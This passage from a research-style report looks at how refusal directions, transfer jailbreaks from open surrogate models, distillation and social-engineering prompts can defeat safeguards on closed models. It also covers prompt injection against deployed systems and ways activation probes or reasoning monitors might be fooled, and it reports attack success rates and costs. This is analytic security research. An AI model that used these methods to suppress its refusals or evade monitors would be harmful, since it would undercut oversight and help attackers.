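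*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* covers 42 pairs of models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, and its results also vary widely between pairs. The map is trained to match layers across the two models, and it predicts each target layer from a mix of several source layers. A refusal-suppressing vector from Qwen2.5-7B made Llama-3.2-1B give unsafe answers to 90.5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. A vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 6.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, although the two models belong to the same family. Success also depended on how layers were paired. Carrying a vector from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.2-1B worked on 89.5 per cent of requests with the learned layer map, but on 0.3 per cent when each layer was matched to a single layer at the same relative depth.

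In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied harmful calls to outside software, a behaviour closer to what a saboteur might want, and computed a direction associated with these calls. One user asked for a filter that would exclude job candidates who had attended public schools or lived in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refused, but it proposed the discriminatory call when steered with a direction taken from a smaller model in the same family.

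The researchers carried directions to three larger models, using maps fitted only on harmless activity. The rate of unsafe calls rose by 76.0 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, 27.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.6 points in Ministral-3-14B. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. In a stricter control, the researchers shuffled the labels recording which prompts had led to unsafe calls and computed a direction from the shuffled labels. This direction raised the rate in Llama-3.1-70B by 46.5 points, more than the real one did, so the effect in that model can't be attributed to a carried representation of unsafe behaviour. The automatic judges were also unreliable, as two of them disagreed on 59 per cent of that model's candidate calls.

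Neither of these last two studies used harmful requests to fit its maps, so the results are likely to be uneven if Armstrong and colleagues' account is correct. This is a guess, because neither study measured coverage.

### What access the transfer requires

Fitting the map requires reading the target's activations on the same prompts given to the source, and applying the carried direction requires changing the target's activations as it runs. Bonás and colleagues also had to observe the target's behavior at several steering strengths to choose one. The method with the learned layer map reads and edits the running model's activations at every token.

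A customer of a closed model can do none of this. Armstrong and colleagues say so, and add that anyone with the necessary access could find the refusal direction in the target without a map. In their results, with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, a direction built in the target itself recovered 97 per cent of the usual effect, compared with 103 per cent for a carried one. A spy who has copied a rival's weights would therefore save almost no work by using an open model's refusal direction.

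Carrying a direction saves more when the examples that define it are expensive to label, as they might be for a behaviour that only specialists can recognise. The carried direction for correct science answers did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model. Not having to label 25 questions saves a state or a large company little. Armstrong and colleagues also used the direction only to score answers, not to steer a model.

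Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, offer a partial exception to the need for activations. They fit their map on the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert a model's final vector into token probabilities. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so each token has a row in both models' matrices, and 100,000 pairs of rows are enough to fit the map without running any prompts. They report that steering vectors carried this way work within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. An attacker who obtained only that matrix from a closed model and had an open model with the same vocabulary could in principle fit the same map, but would still need write access to use the vector.

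The intruder described earlier, who has taken over an internal tool for adjusting activations, comes closest to having a use for a direction carried over from another model. If the tool could write activations but not display them, the intruder could not compute a direction in the target model and would want one from elsewhere. But fitting the usual map between models also requires reading the target's activations. The intruder would have to get those from another source, such as a stolen copy of the target, and with that copy they could compute the direction directly.

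The general findings carry over to other models even though the intervention does not. Someone who studies open models learns that a refusal direction probably exists in other chat models, that a few dozen prompts can be enough to find it, and roughly where to look. A layer halfway through the model worked for nine of the ten refusal targets, while Qwen2.5-72B needed one three-quarters of the way through. This knowledge would help an attacker who later gained access to a rival's weights only slightly, because finding the direction from scratch is already quick.

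None of these studies tested a closed frontier model, and outsiders cannot check whether the correspondence holds in one. The largest target had 72 billion weights, and Armstrong and colleagues compressed their two largest models to fit their hardware. Bonás and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' option to reason at length before answering, which many frontier models now do. The studies also leave open whether a map fitted on a stolen copy would still work after the company updated the model, and whether anyone could estimate a usable map from a model's text output alone.

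## Text attacks built on open models and used on closed ones

A closed model's customers control only the text they send, so they cannot insert a refusal direction found in an open model, but they can use it to choose their text. An attacker can measure how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction in the open model, search for wording that weakens the activation, and send that wording to the closed model. Security researchers call this a transfer attack and the open model a surrogate. The attacker needs white-box access to the surrogate, but only an ordinary account with the rival's service.

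Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gave the strongest evidence that text attacks built on open models work on closed ones. They searched for attack text using one open model, Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, and then tried it on closed models from OpenAI. The text drew harmful answers to 76 per cent of test requests from GPT-4o, 48 per cent from o1-preview and 66 per cent from o3-mini.

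### Searching for text that weakens refusal

Automated jailbreaks commonly search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model likely to begin its reply with a stock phrase of agreement. This takes no knowledge of how the model represents refusal. Huang and colleagues erased the surrogate's refusal direction, recorded how it then answered a harmful request, and used that answer as the search target instead of the stock phrase. They also penalised text that left a large component along the refusal direction in the surrogate's activations. Text that does well on both measures makes the unedited surrogate behave much as it would with the direction erased.

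They tried this goal with two existing search methods. GCG swaps individual tokens and usually produces gibberish. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak and repeatedly rewords it, keeping the most successful versions. AutoDAN did better on all four GPT models where they compared the two, so the highest success rates depend partly on human writing as well as on the refusal direction.

The team ran one search for each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and each search produced one text. They kept the text that worked on the most requests, added it to 50 new AdvBench requests, and sent each of these once to each closed model. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged whether each reply was harmful.

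Their query count implies that they used Llama-3 to pick the winning text. But their general definition of the best text would also allow using the target to pick it, which would take up to 2,500 more queries and give the rival more chances to notice the attack.

### Results on closed models

The table compares AutoDAN with and without the refusal direction. The figures are percentages of the 50 new requests. In the last two columns, a request counts as a success if any of the 50 texts worked on it.

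| Target | Ordinary search, best text | With refusal direction, best text | Ordinary search, any of 50 | With refusal direction, any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 52 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 76 | 70 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 86 | 68 | 90 |
| o3-mini | 28 | 66 | 38 | 78 |

With a single text, using the refusal direction raised the success rate on every model. The gain on GPT-4o was only 10 requests out of 50, which could be due to chance, but it was 19 out of 50 on both GPT-4 and o3-mini. The success rate of GCG, which needs no human-written starting point, rose from 2 to 22 per cent on GPT-4o and from 20 to 86 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

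A competing method, SCAV, also uses the surrogate's internals, by training a classifier on its activations. With one text, it succeeded on 60 per cent of requests in GPT-4o and 40 per cent in o3-mini. With 50 texts, it reached 92 and 80 per cent, slightly more than the refusal direction did. An attacker who can make many attempts therefore gains from studying the surrogate's internals, but doesn't need the refusal direction to do so.

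Success rates were lower on 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection the search had not used. With HarmBench's own judge, the best text succeeded on 56 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, 43 per cent to o1-mini and 26 per cent to GPT-4.

OpenAI's o1 service also had a filter that rejected some prompts, apparently before they reached the model. When Huang and colleagues tried all 50 texts on 50 requests in o1-mini, the filter blocked 1,023 of the 2,500 attempts, the model refused 939 and 538 (22 per cent) succeeded. The best text alone succeeded 54 per cent of the time. An attacker who couldn't tell a good text from an average one would have a much lower success rate than the headline figures.

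These targets are now old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 before 2024, GPT-4o and the first o1 models in 2024, and o3-mini in early 2025.

### The hardened open model

Huang and colleagues also attacked Llama-3-RR, an open model that its developers had trained to resist jailbreaks by disrupting the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. Their best text succeeded on 25 per cent of HarmBench requests, and for 65 per cent of requests at least one of the 50 texts worked. Ordinary GCG had succeeded on 2.5 per cent, even with full access to the model.

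The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the 2.5 per cent comes from the earlier paper that introduced the defence, and the team did not repeat that test. Llama-3-RR is also a modified version of the surrogate, Llama-3. When the team erased Llama-3's refusal direction from Llama-3-RR, the model gave harmful answers to 94 per cent of 50 requests, so the hardening had left that mechanism largely in place. This case is closer to an attack on a rival's fine-tuned version of a known open model than to an attack on a model built separately.

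### Why the same text works on different requests and models

If these texts work by weakening refusal, the ones that weaken it most should transfer best. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four open models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights. For each added text, they measured a "push":

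push = a·v − a′·v

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ is the activation after the text is added. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (3, 4) and a′ = (2, 1). Then a·v = 5 and a′·v = 2, so the push is 5 − 2 = 3. A larger push means the text has moved the model further from refusing.

They used GCG to produce 100 texts for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each text on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. In three of the four models, the push predicted success better than either how strongly the bare request activated refusal or how far the text moved activations in unrelated directions. In the fourth, Vicuna-13B, how strongly the bare request activated refusal mattered more. In a separate analysis, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted little.

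Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For texts transferred from Llama to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other two properties at their averages. In the opposite direction, so few texts worked that none of the three properties had a detectable effect. The explanation fits Huang's results, but direct evidence for it across models is limited.

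It also leaves open why text that pushes one model away from refusal should push another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for an answer in the models' representations of harmless text. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. They then compared the lists from two models:

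similarity = pairs of neighbours found in both models ÷ pairs found in either

If a prompt has 100 neighbours in each model and 60 of them are the same, the similarity for that prompt is 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. This method doesn't require the two models to share coordinates or have activations of the same length.

They then tested 33 known jailbreak techniques on 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 combinations. They drew 10 replies from each model for each combination, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. Angell and colleagues call the average of the 10 scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. One reply scoring 0.9 and nine scoring 0 would give a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Success is the better measure for an attacker who can keep asking until one reply is useful.

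The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion weights. Since the similarity score uses only harmless prompts, the result suggests that jailbreaks exploit something general in how models represent text, not just a gap in one company's safety training.

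### Making the surrogate more like the target

An attacker can't measure this similarity for a closed model, because that requires the target's activations, but may be able to increase it. Angell and colleagues tried this through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. They collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a surrogate from a different family on them. To keep the surrogate's safety training intact, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. They sent the target no harmful requests at this stage, so a provider watching for such requests would have seen nothing unusual.

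The researchers did this for three pairs of models. When Qwen-2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, the similarity between them rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like sharing 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change came early in training. In every pair, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate transferred better to the target after this training. This held for the standard collection of jailbreaks and for new text the researchers built on the surrogate using its refusal direction.

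The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the surrogate and saw transfer improve. But transfer didn't rise in step with similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Distillation within a model family barely changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already similar. The experiment shows that harmless answers can improve a surrogate, but all the targets were open models, so it doesn't show how much this would help against a commercial service. Some companies have collected rivals' answers on a large scale to train their own models, so collecting the necessary data is plausible.

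### Where text falls short of steering

The search for text that imitates a steering vector, described earlier, gave much weaker results. Akar built a separate string for each request, but also looked for a single string that would work on many requests and tried it on related models. The refusal tests used two sets of requests, of 22 and 20. The table gives success rates in per cent, with HarmBench's classifier judging the harmful answers.

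| String built on | String used on | Answers in German | Harmful answers, first and second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-1.1-2B | 65 | 9 and 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 0 and 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95 | 32 and 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 60 | 9 and 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 95 | 5 and 10 |

With no added text, the four main models in the thesis gave harmful answers to between 5 and 14 per cent of the requests in the first set. Several of the transferred refusal strings therefore had no measurable effect. The same strings worked on 32 to 59 per cent of new requests in the first set when used on the models Akar had built them with, so the problem was mainly in transferring them to other models.

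Having GPT-5.5 rewrite the Gemma string into readable text halfway through the search greatly improved the attack that makes a model answer in German. The rewritten string worked on all 30 test prompts in Gemma-2-9B. The rewritten string for stopping refusals succeeded on only about 5 per cent of requests in the same model. A readable string can ask for an answer in German, but safety training teaches a model to resist plain requests to stop refusing.

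Akar concludes that a refusal string built for one model is of little use against another. That is a fair conclusion about this method, but Huang's results show that it isn't true of transfer attacks in general. Huang's team produced 50 texts and kept the best, and their most successful texts began from a human-written jailbreak. Akar built one string at a time from a meaningless starting point, on models with at most 4 billion weights. The fully automatic version of Huang's attack had a success rate of only 22 per cent on GPT-4o, so selection and human writing probably account for much of the difference.

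In all of these experiments, the attacker acts as a customer who writes the whole request. To disrupt the rival's own use of the model, the attacker would have to place the text where the rival's system would read it, such as in a document, and the text would have to work alongside instructions the attacker had not written. The German results suggest that text can redirect a model's behaviour as well as get it to do things it would otherwise refuse. But in these tests the string always came directly after the user's request, where an attack is far easier.

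### How the judge affects the result

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The simplest check counts any reply without refusal phrases as a success, but such a reply can still say nothing useful. On Gemma-2-2B, Akar's strings passed this phrase check on 91 per cent of requests, while HarmBench's classifier found harmful content in only 27 per cent. The gap was wider for Subspace Rerouting, an earlier method from Winninger and colleagues (2025) that also searches for text using the model's internals. In a test that followed the original design, its strings passed the phrase check every time but produced harmful content in 4.5 per cent of cases.

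Akar could not reproduce the success rates that Winninger and colleagues had reported. The HarmBench classifier gave substantially lower rates even on their original outputs, and Akar attributes the difference to the choice of judge. Angell and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments. Weaker judges counted harmless replies as successful jailbreaks because the model had not refused, which made transfer look much more common than it was.

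The phrase check is even less useful on newer models. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI now trains its models to answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. Someone who asks about explosives may get advice on safe handling and a list of licensed professionals, which a crude judge would count as a successful attack.

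Huang and colleagues avoided phrase matching because it overestimates success. They believe that Llama Guard 2 underestimates it, for example by missing harmful replies in foreign languages and fake news stories, so they regard their rates as lower bounds. Their own comparison of judges only partly supports this. On HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 2 gave a success rate of 44 per cent for GPT-4o, below the 56 per cent from HarmBench's classifier, but for GPT-4 it gave the higher rate, 32 per cent against 26. The rates are therefore uncertain by about 10 points, which is too little to explain a success rate of 76 per cent.

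### What the refusal signal adds to an ordinary search

An attacker with a surrogate model could run GCG or AutoDAN without knowing anything about refusal directions. Interpretability contributes whatever the refusal signal adds to the same search, and the studies have conflicting results on what it adds.

Huang and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on the surrogate itself from 2 to 50 per cent by penalising the refusal signal, and to 58 per cent by also using the ablated model's answer as the goal. Ball and colleagues made a similar change on Llama-3.2-1B, rewarding GCG for a larger push, and gained much less. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 552 of 40,000 combinations of text and request (1.4 per cent), and the best setting succeeded on 855 (2.1 per cent). The two strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG.

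Part of this gap comes from how the two teams counted. Huang's figures cover each text only on the request it was designed for, whereas Ball's cover every text on every request, including many bad matches. Huang's method also penalised the signal at every layer, and the two teams used different surrogates. Without a test of both methods on the same model, it isn't clear which difference matters most.

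More sophisticated interpretability does not necessarily produce a better attack. Huang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, to find the features connected with refusal. The resulting attack succeeded on 16 per cent of requests in Llama-3, compared with 50 per cent for a similar attack based on the refusal direction. It transferred better to Llama-2, where it succeeded on 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other attack.

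The refusal signal might instead save time. AutoDAN normally has to run every candidate text through the whole surrogate. In *Refusal Before Decoding* (May 2026), Collu, Conte and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict refusal from the activations at an early or middle layer. They could then score each candidate after running only part of the model, and generate full replies only for the most promising ones.

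On two models with 3 billion and 4 billion weights, this cut the time for each round of the search by about half or slightly more, with no drop in the success rate for the best versions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the time fell from 0.69 to 0.36 seconds and every request still succeeded. On Qwen-3.6-27B, using a middle layer cut each round from 17.4 seconds to between 4.8 and 7.1, but the success rate fell from 89 per cent to between 79 and 82. The saving over a whole attack may be different, because the number of rounds varies a great deal.

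Collu and colleagues then reversed the signal and kept the candidates that the classifier expected the model to refuse. Success hardly changed on the two small models, so AutoDAN's rewording evidently accounted for most of it, and the time saved came from running less of the model. The signal seems to matter more on the 27-billion-weight model. Attacks on that model succeeded on only about 30 per cent of requests when the classifier read the first layer, where the refusal signal is probably still weak. But the researchers report the reversed test only for the small models, so the signal's contribution on the large one remains an inference.

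The classifier's effect on transfer was just as uneven. Ordinary AutoDAN text built on the 27-billion-weight model worked on the 4-billion-weight model for 27 per cent of requests. Using the classifier on the tenth layer raised this to 50 per cent, while using it on the first lowered it to about 5 per cent. The classifier predicted refusal about equally well at most layers, so its accuracy didn't show which layer was best for the attack. An attacker would have to try several layers and test the resulting text, ideally on the target itself.

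Huang's comparison is the main evidence that interpretability raises attack success on closed models, and it is fairly strong for the models the team tested. The time saved matters less to a state or a large company, which can pay for a longer search.

### Whether transfer still works on current models

According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview, Gleave thinks optimised gibberish still works, but attacks built on open models now transfer less well because closed-model companies' training methods have diverged. This fits Angell's finding that transfer depends on similarity between models. Gleave's organisation tests the safeguards of leading models, so his view is worth considering, but the notes include no transfer rates to support it.

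In 2026, FAR.AI combined known jailbreak techniques, mostly forms of persuasion, into about 1,500 attacks that didn't require access to a surrogate model's internals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The results show that safeguards differ greatly between companies, but not how well text optimised on an open model would work against any of the four.

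The experiments by Angell, Ball, Akar and Collu don't settle it either, because they tested only open models. Of these, Qwen-3.6-27B is the closest to a current target. Text that Collu and colleagues built on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded against it on up to 30 per cent of requests, and text built on a smaller Qwen model on up to 38 per cent. Transfer to a recent model is therefore possible, even from a different family. But these figures are for the best of several versions, and the model ran without the filters and monitoring of a commercial service.

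An attacker that collected enough of the target's answers might use distillation to offset the divergence Gleave describes, but this would not reproduce the separate systems that check inputs and outputs. Angell and colleagues recommend that developers rely more on such external classifiers, because safeguards trained into the weights remain exposed to attacks developed on a similar model. Gleave warns that a popular kind of monitor, a probe that reads the model's activations, is less independent than it seems because the same activations also drive the model's answer. Text that shifts them might fool both the probe and the model. A classifier that runs as a separate model doesn't share this weakness, and an attacker would have to query the rival's service to learn the classifier's limits.

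## Jailbreaks made without any view of the model's internals

An attacker may not need a surrogate model. People write jailbreaks by hand, share them online and try them on any model they can reach, without knowing anything about its internals. Where that works, an attacker has little use for findings about refusal directions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how well this approach works against four leading closed models. This is the FAR.AI test mentioned above, and Gleave is a co-author.

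The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Few techniques work alone, so the team combined them, which gave more than 100 million possible attacks. They tried 1,500, of which a program assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500.

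Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the most effective jailbreak techniques are nontechnical and resemble social engineering, the tricks people use to talk others into breaking rules. An attacker might claim professional authority or give the model a character to play.

### What counted as a success

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that only a specialist might recognise as dangerous, and half were plainly harmful. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area, or 54 out of 72. Only 36 requests in each area were technical, so the attack had to succeed on at least half of the plainly harmful ones to reach 54. The threshold is high because someone planning a cyberattack has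 many questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of limited use.

To save money, the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per area and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than 4. Attacks that passed went on to 24 requests and then to all 72. If all requests were equally hard, an attack with a true success rate of 75 per cent would fail the first check only about 3 per cent of the time, so the team probably missed few universal jailbreaks this way.

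An automatic judge gave each reply three scores from 0 to 1, for how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details it contained from a list written for that request. To count as a success, a reply had to score at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. A reply that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would count as a failure, even if it contained no refusal. This scoring avoids the main fault of the phrase checks described earlier.

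Team members also labelled 600 replies by hand. Against those labels, the judge counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones, so the test probably undercounts successes. If the judge missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 95 per cent of requests would score about 73 per cent and fall below the threshold.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Gleave cites research from ETH Zürich in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, and later work from Anthropic in which newer models lost almost none. He advises against relying on such losses for safety.

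### Results and cost

The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the team found for each model in July 2026. The last column gives the average cost of finding one by random search, in fees for using the model.

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
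| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. But the two sets tended to succeed in the same areas on the same models. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively and did not find new kinds of weakness.

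The low prices are averages across areas, calculated by dividing the team's spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. But Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wants one jailbreak in a particular area, and stops on finding it, would spend $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, notes that a simple web search turns up some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes. A state or a large company could easily pay for the rest.

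The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, since the search found nothing to put a price on. If a fraction p of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of trying n at random and finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 1,000 attacks of one kind all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. The team converted a limit like this into a minimum cost. They give the same minimum wherever random search found nothing, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguards, and it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

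Random search also found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gleave thinks this is partly because all the companies started with biology and partly because harmful biology questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones. A model's overall reputation for weak safeguards is therefore a poor guide to its safeguards in any one subject.

In August 2026, the security company F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The ranking may not last, because F5 Labs' running comparison, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has since listed a later model, Grok 4.7, in third place.

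### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI fixed its attack prompts in advance. It excluded methods that revise a prompt based on the model's replies, because repeating that search for every attack and request would have taken too many resources. The team acknowledges that these adaptive methods can work on well-guarded models after fixed prompts stop making progress. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that automated black-box search can get past strong safeguards. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to attackers who don't adapt their prompts after a refusal.

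Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker kept adjusting their approach. Its report, *proprietary problems*, covers 15 closed models, mostly older than those FAR.AI tested. The attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2 per cent with single prompts to 11.2 per cent in conversations, and on GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent. On Gemini 3 Pro it rose from about 18 to 73 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts.

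These are success rates for individual attacks, so a rate of 11 per cent on a Claude model is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak on its successors. Cisco's figure is more relevant to someone who needs a single answer, and FAR.AI's finding to someone who needs reliable help over a whole project.

The success of attacks also depended heavily on the operator's settings. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by 45 percentage points. An attacker who practised on the public version of a rival's model could easily misjudge how well an attack would work on a version with different settings.

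### Weeks for closed models, hours for open ones

Gleave says his team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-guarded closed models. His team has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. At first sight, the difference seems to show how much access to the weights helps.

The comparison between open and closed models isn't a clean test of whether seeing the weights helps. Whoever runs an open model can leave out the external filters that protect a hosted service, and Gleave says that open-model developers have also neglected some of the refusal training that closed-model companies use. Both differences would make an open model faster to jailbreak, even for an attacker who never looked at its weights. His team usually needs at least a few weeks to set up a new open model for fine-tuning, so the quick results presumably come from simpler methods. A fair comparison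 would give two equally skilled teams the same model with the same filters and let only one team see the model's internals. FAR.AI has not published such a test.

The estimate for closed models may also understate the difficulty for a rival. FAR.AI tests models for developers and has sometimes had access to versions without external safeguards. That access would help it work out which layer of defense was blocking an attack, whereas an ordinary customer sees only that the attempt failed.

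A rival that finds a jailbreak may not be able to use it for long. Gleave compares the best jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use draws attention. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but the company can retrain an external filter cheaply. It can also close accounts that repeatedly trigger its safeguards, though this is a weak barrier at present because resellers offer new accounts even in countries where the company has banned them.

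### Whether the defender now has the advantage

Gleave worked for about a decade on attacks that fool machine-learning systems, and for most of that time he thought the attacker would keep the advantage. He now thinks that "with the right technologies" the defender can win when the attacker wants detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation.

His argument depends on how many errors an attacker has to cause. The older attacks needed only one, such as a barely visible change to a picture that made an image classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who wants a model's help planning a cyberattack has to keep it following the harmful request through thousands of tokens, and repeatedly get past every system that checks the request, the model's reasoning and its answer. Gleave's team can usually jailbreak the main model, but finds it hard to stop the model from describing the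 harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor can see it.

FAR.AI's results partly support Gleave, because two companies' models withstood every attack in the test. Timm and colleagues say those models' safeguards appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences. But the test excluded the adaptive attacks most likely to break them, and Gleave says current safeguards are probably not enough to stop a nation state. He is also less hopeful about restricting knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A company can refuse most questions about pathogens without losing many customers, but it can't refuse everything that resembles hacking, because much ordinary programming looks similar.

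Gleave's reason for optimism does not carry over easily to counter-AI. An attacker who wants an intelligence system to overlook one document may need only a single error from the model, not prolonged cooperation. That is closer to the picture-labelling problem, about which he was pessimistic.

### What a view of the internals could add

There is a strong case that interpretability is of little use to an attacker when a model is weakly guarded. An attacker doesn't need a refusal direction to get harmful answers from a model that a $58 search using mostly public techniques can jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies the same reasoning in its draft system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond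 what attackers can already get from other models or tools. By that measure, a sophisticated attack on Grok 4.5 would have added little in July 2026, except perhaps in biology.

Knowledge of a model's internals could still help against the best-guarded models. If fixed prompts fail, an attacker has to search for one that works, and knowing how refusal works might make that search more efficient. Gleave says that the strongest attacks start with persuasion, which may work on only a few requests, and then use optimisation to make the result reliable. Signals from inside a model could help with that second step, as they did when Huang and colleagues used signals from Llama-3 to build text that they then used against o3-mini.

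But failure by one method isn't evidence that another would succeed. The attacker can see inside only its own surrogate, which may not closely resemble the target and lacks the service's filters and account checks. Skilled people and automated search can also break these models by trial and error on the service itself. To be useful, white-box knowledge would therefore have to save a significant part of those weeks of work or reduce the number of queries that might expose the attacker. Either is plausible, but none of the studies described so far measured either on a current, well-guarded service.

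Differences in how well models resist jailbreaks also matter more to a state trying to subvert a rival's system than to a criminal who wants help with malware. The criminal can switch to whichever model complies, but the state has to attack the model its rival uses, even if others are easier to jailbreak.

### From misuse tests to tests of counter-AI

FAR.AI measured misuse of a chatbot. As in the transfer experiments, the attacker was a customer who wrote the whole request, and a successful attack did not affect anyone else's use of the model. Benchmarks with national security in their names often measure the same thing. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, has more than 1,010 prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. It tests whether a model helps someone who threatens national security, not whether an enemy could turn a government's own model against that government.

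Prompt injection is closer to counter-AI, because the attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's system will read, such as a web page or an email. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests of this by the security company Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of compromise within 15 attacks, at 2.3 per cent, while the rate for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

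Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that failed FAR.AI's test. The models are a generation apart, so this doesn't prove that the two kinds of resistance are independent, but they probably differ. An instruction to leave a paragraph out of a summary looks harmless. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents has no obvious reason to refuse it, so an attacker may have no refusal to suppress.

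Testers of a deployed government or military system would have to give the attacker only the channels a real adversary has. For a system that summarises reports, that might mean planting text in a few public documents, without seeing the operator's instructions or the system's answers. This is close to Bastian's "hidden box", and much harder than attacking through an account. The testers would also have to test the complete system, including its search tools, its permissions and the people who check its work.

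The main result would be how often the system makes the error the adversary wanted when attacked, compared with how often it does so in normal use. Suppose an assistant overlooks 3 of 100 important reports in normal use and 40 of 100 when they contain planted text. The attack accounts for 37 of the 40 failures. If human reviewers catch 30 of those 37, the attack still causes 7 reports to be missed.

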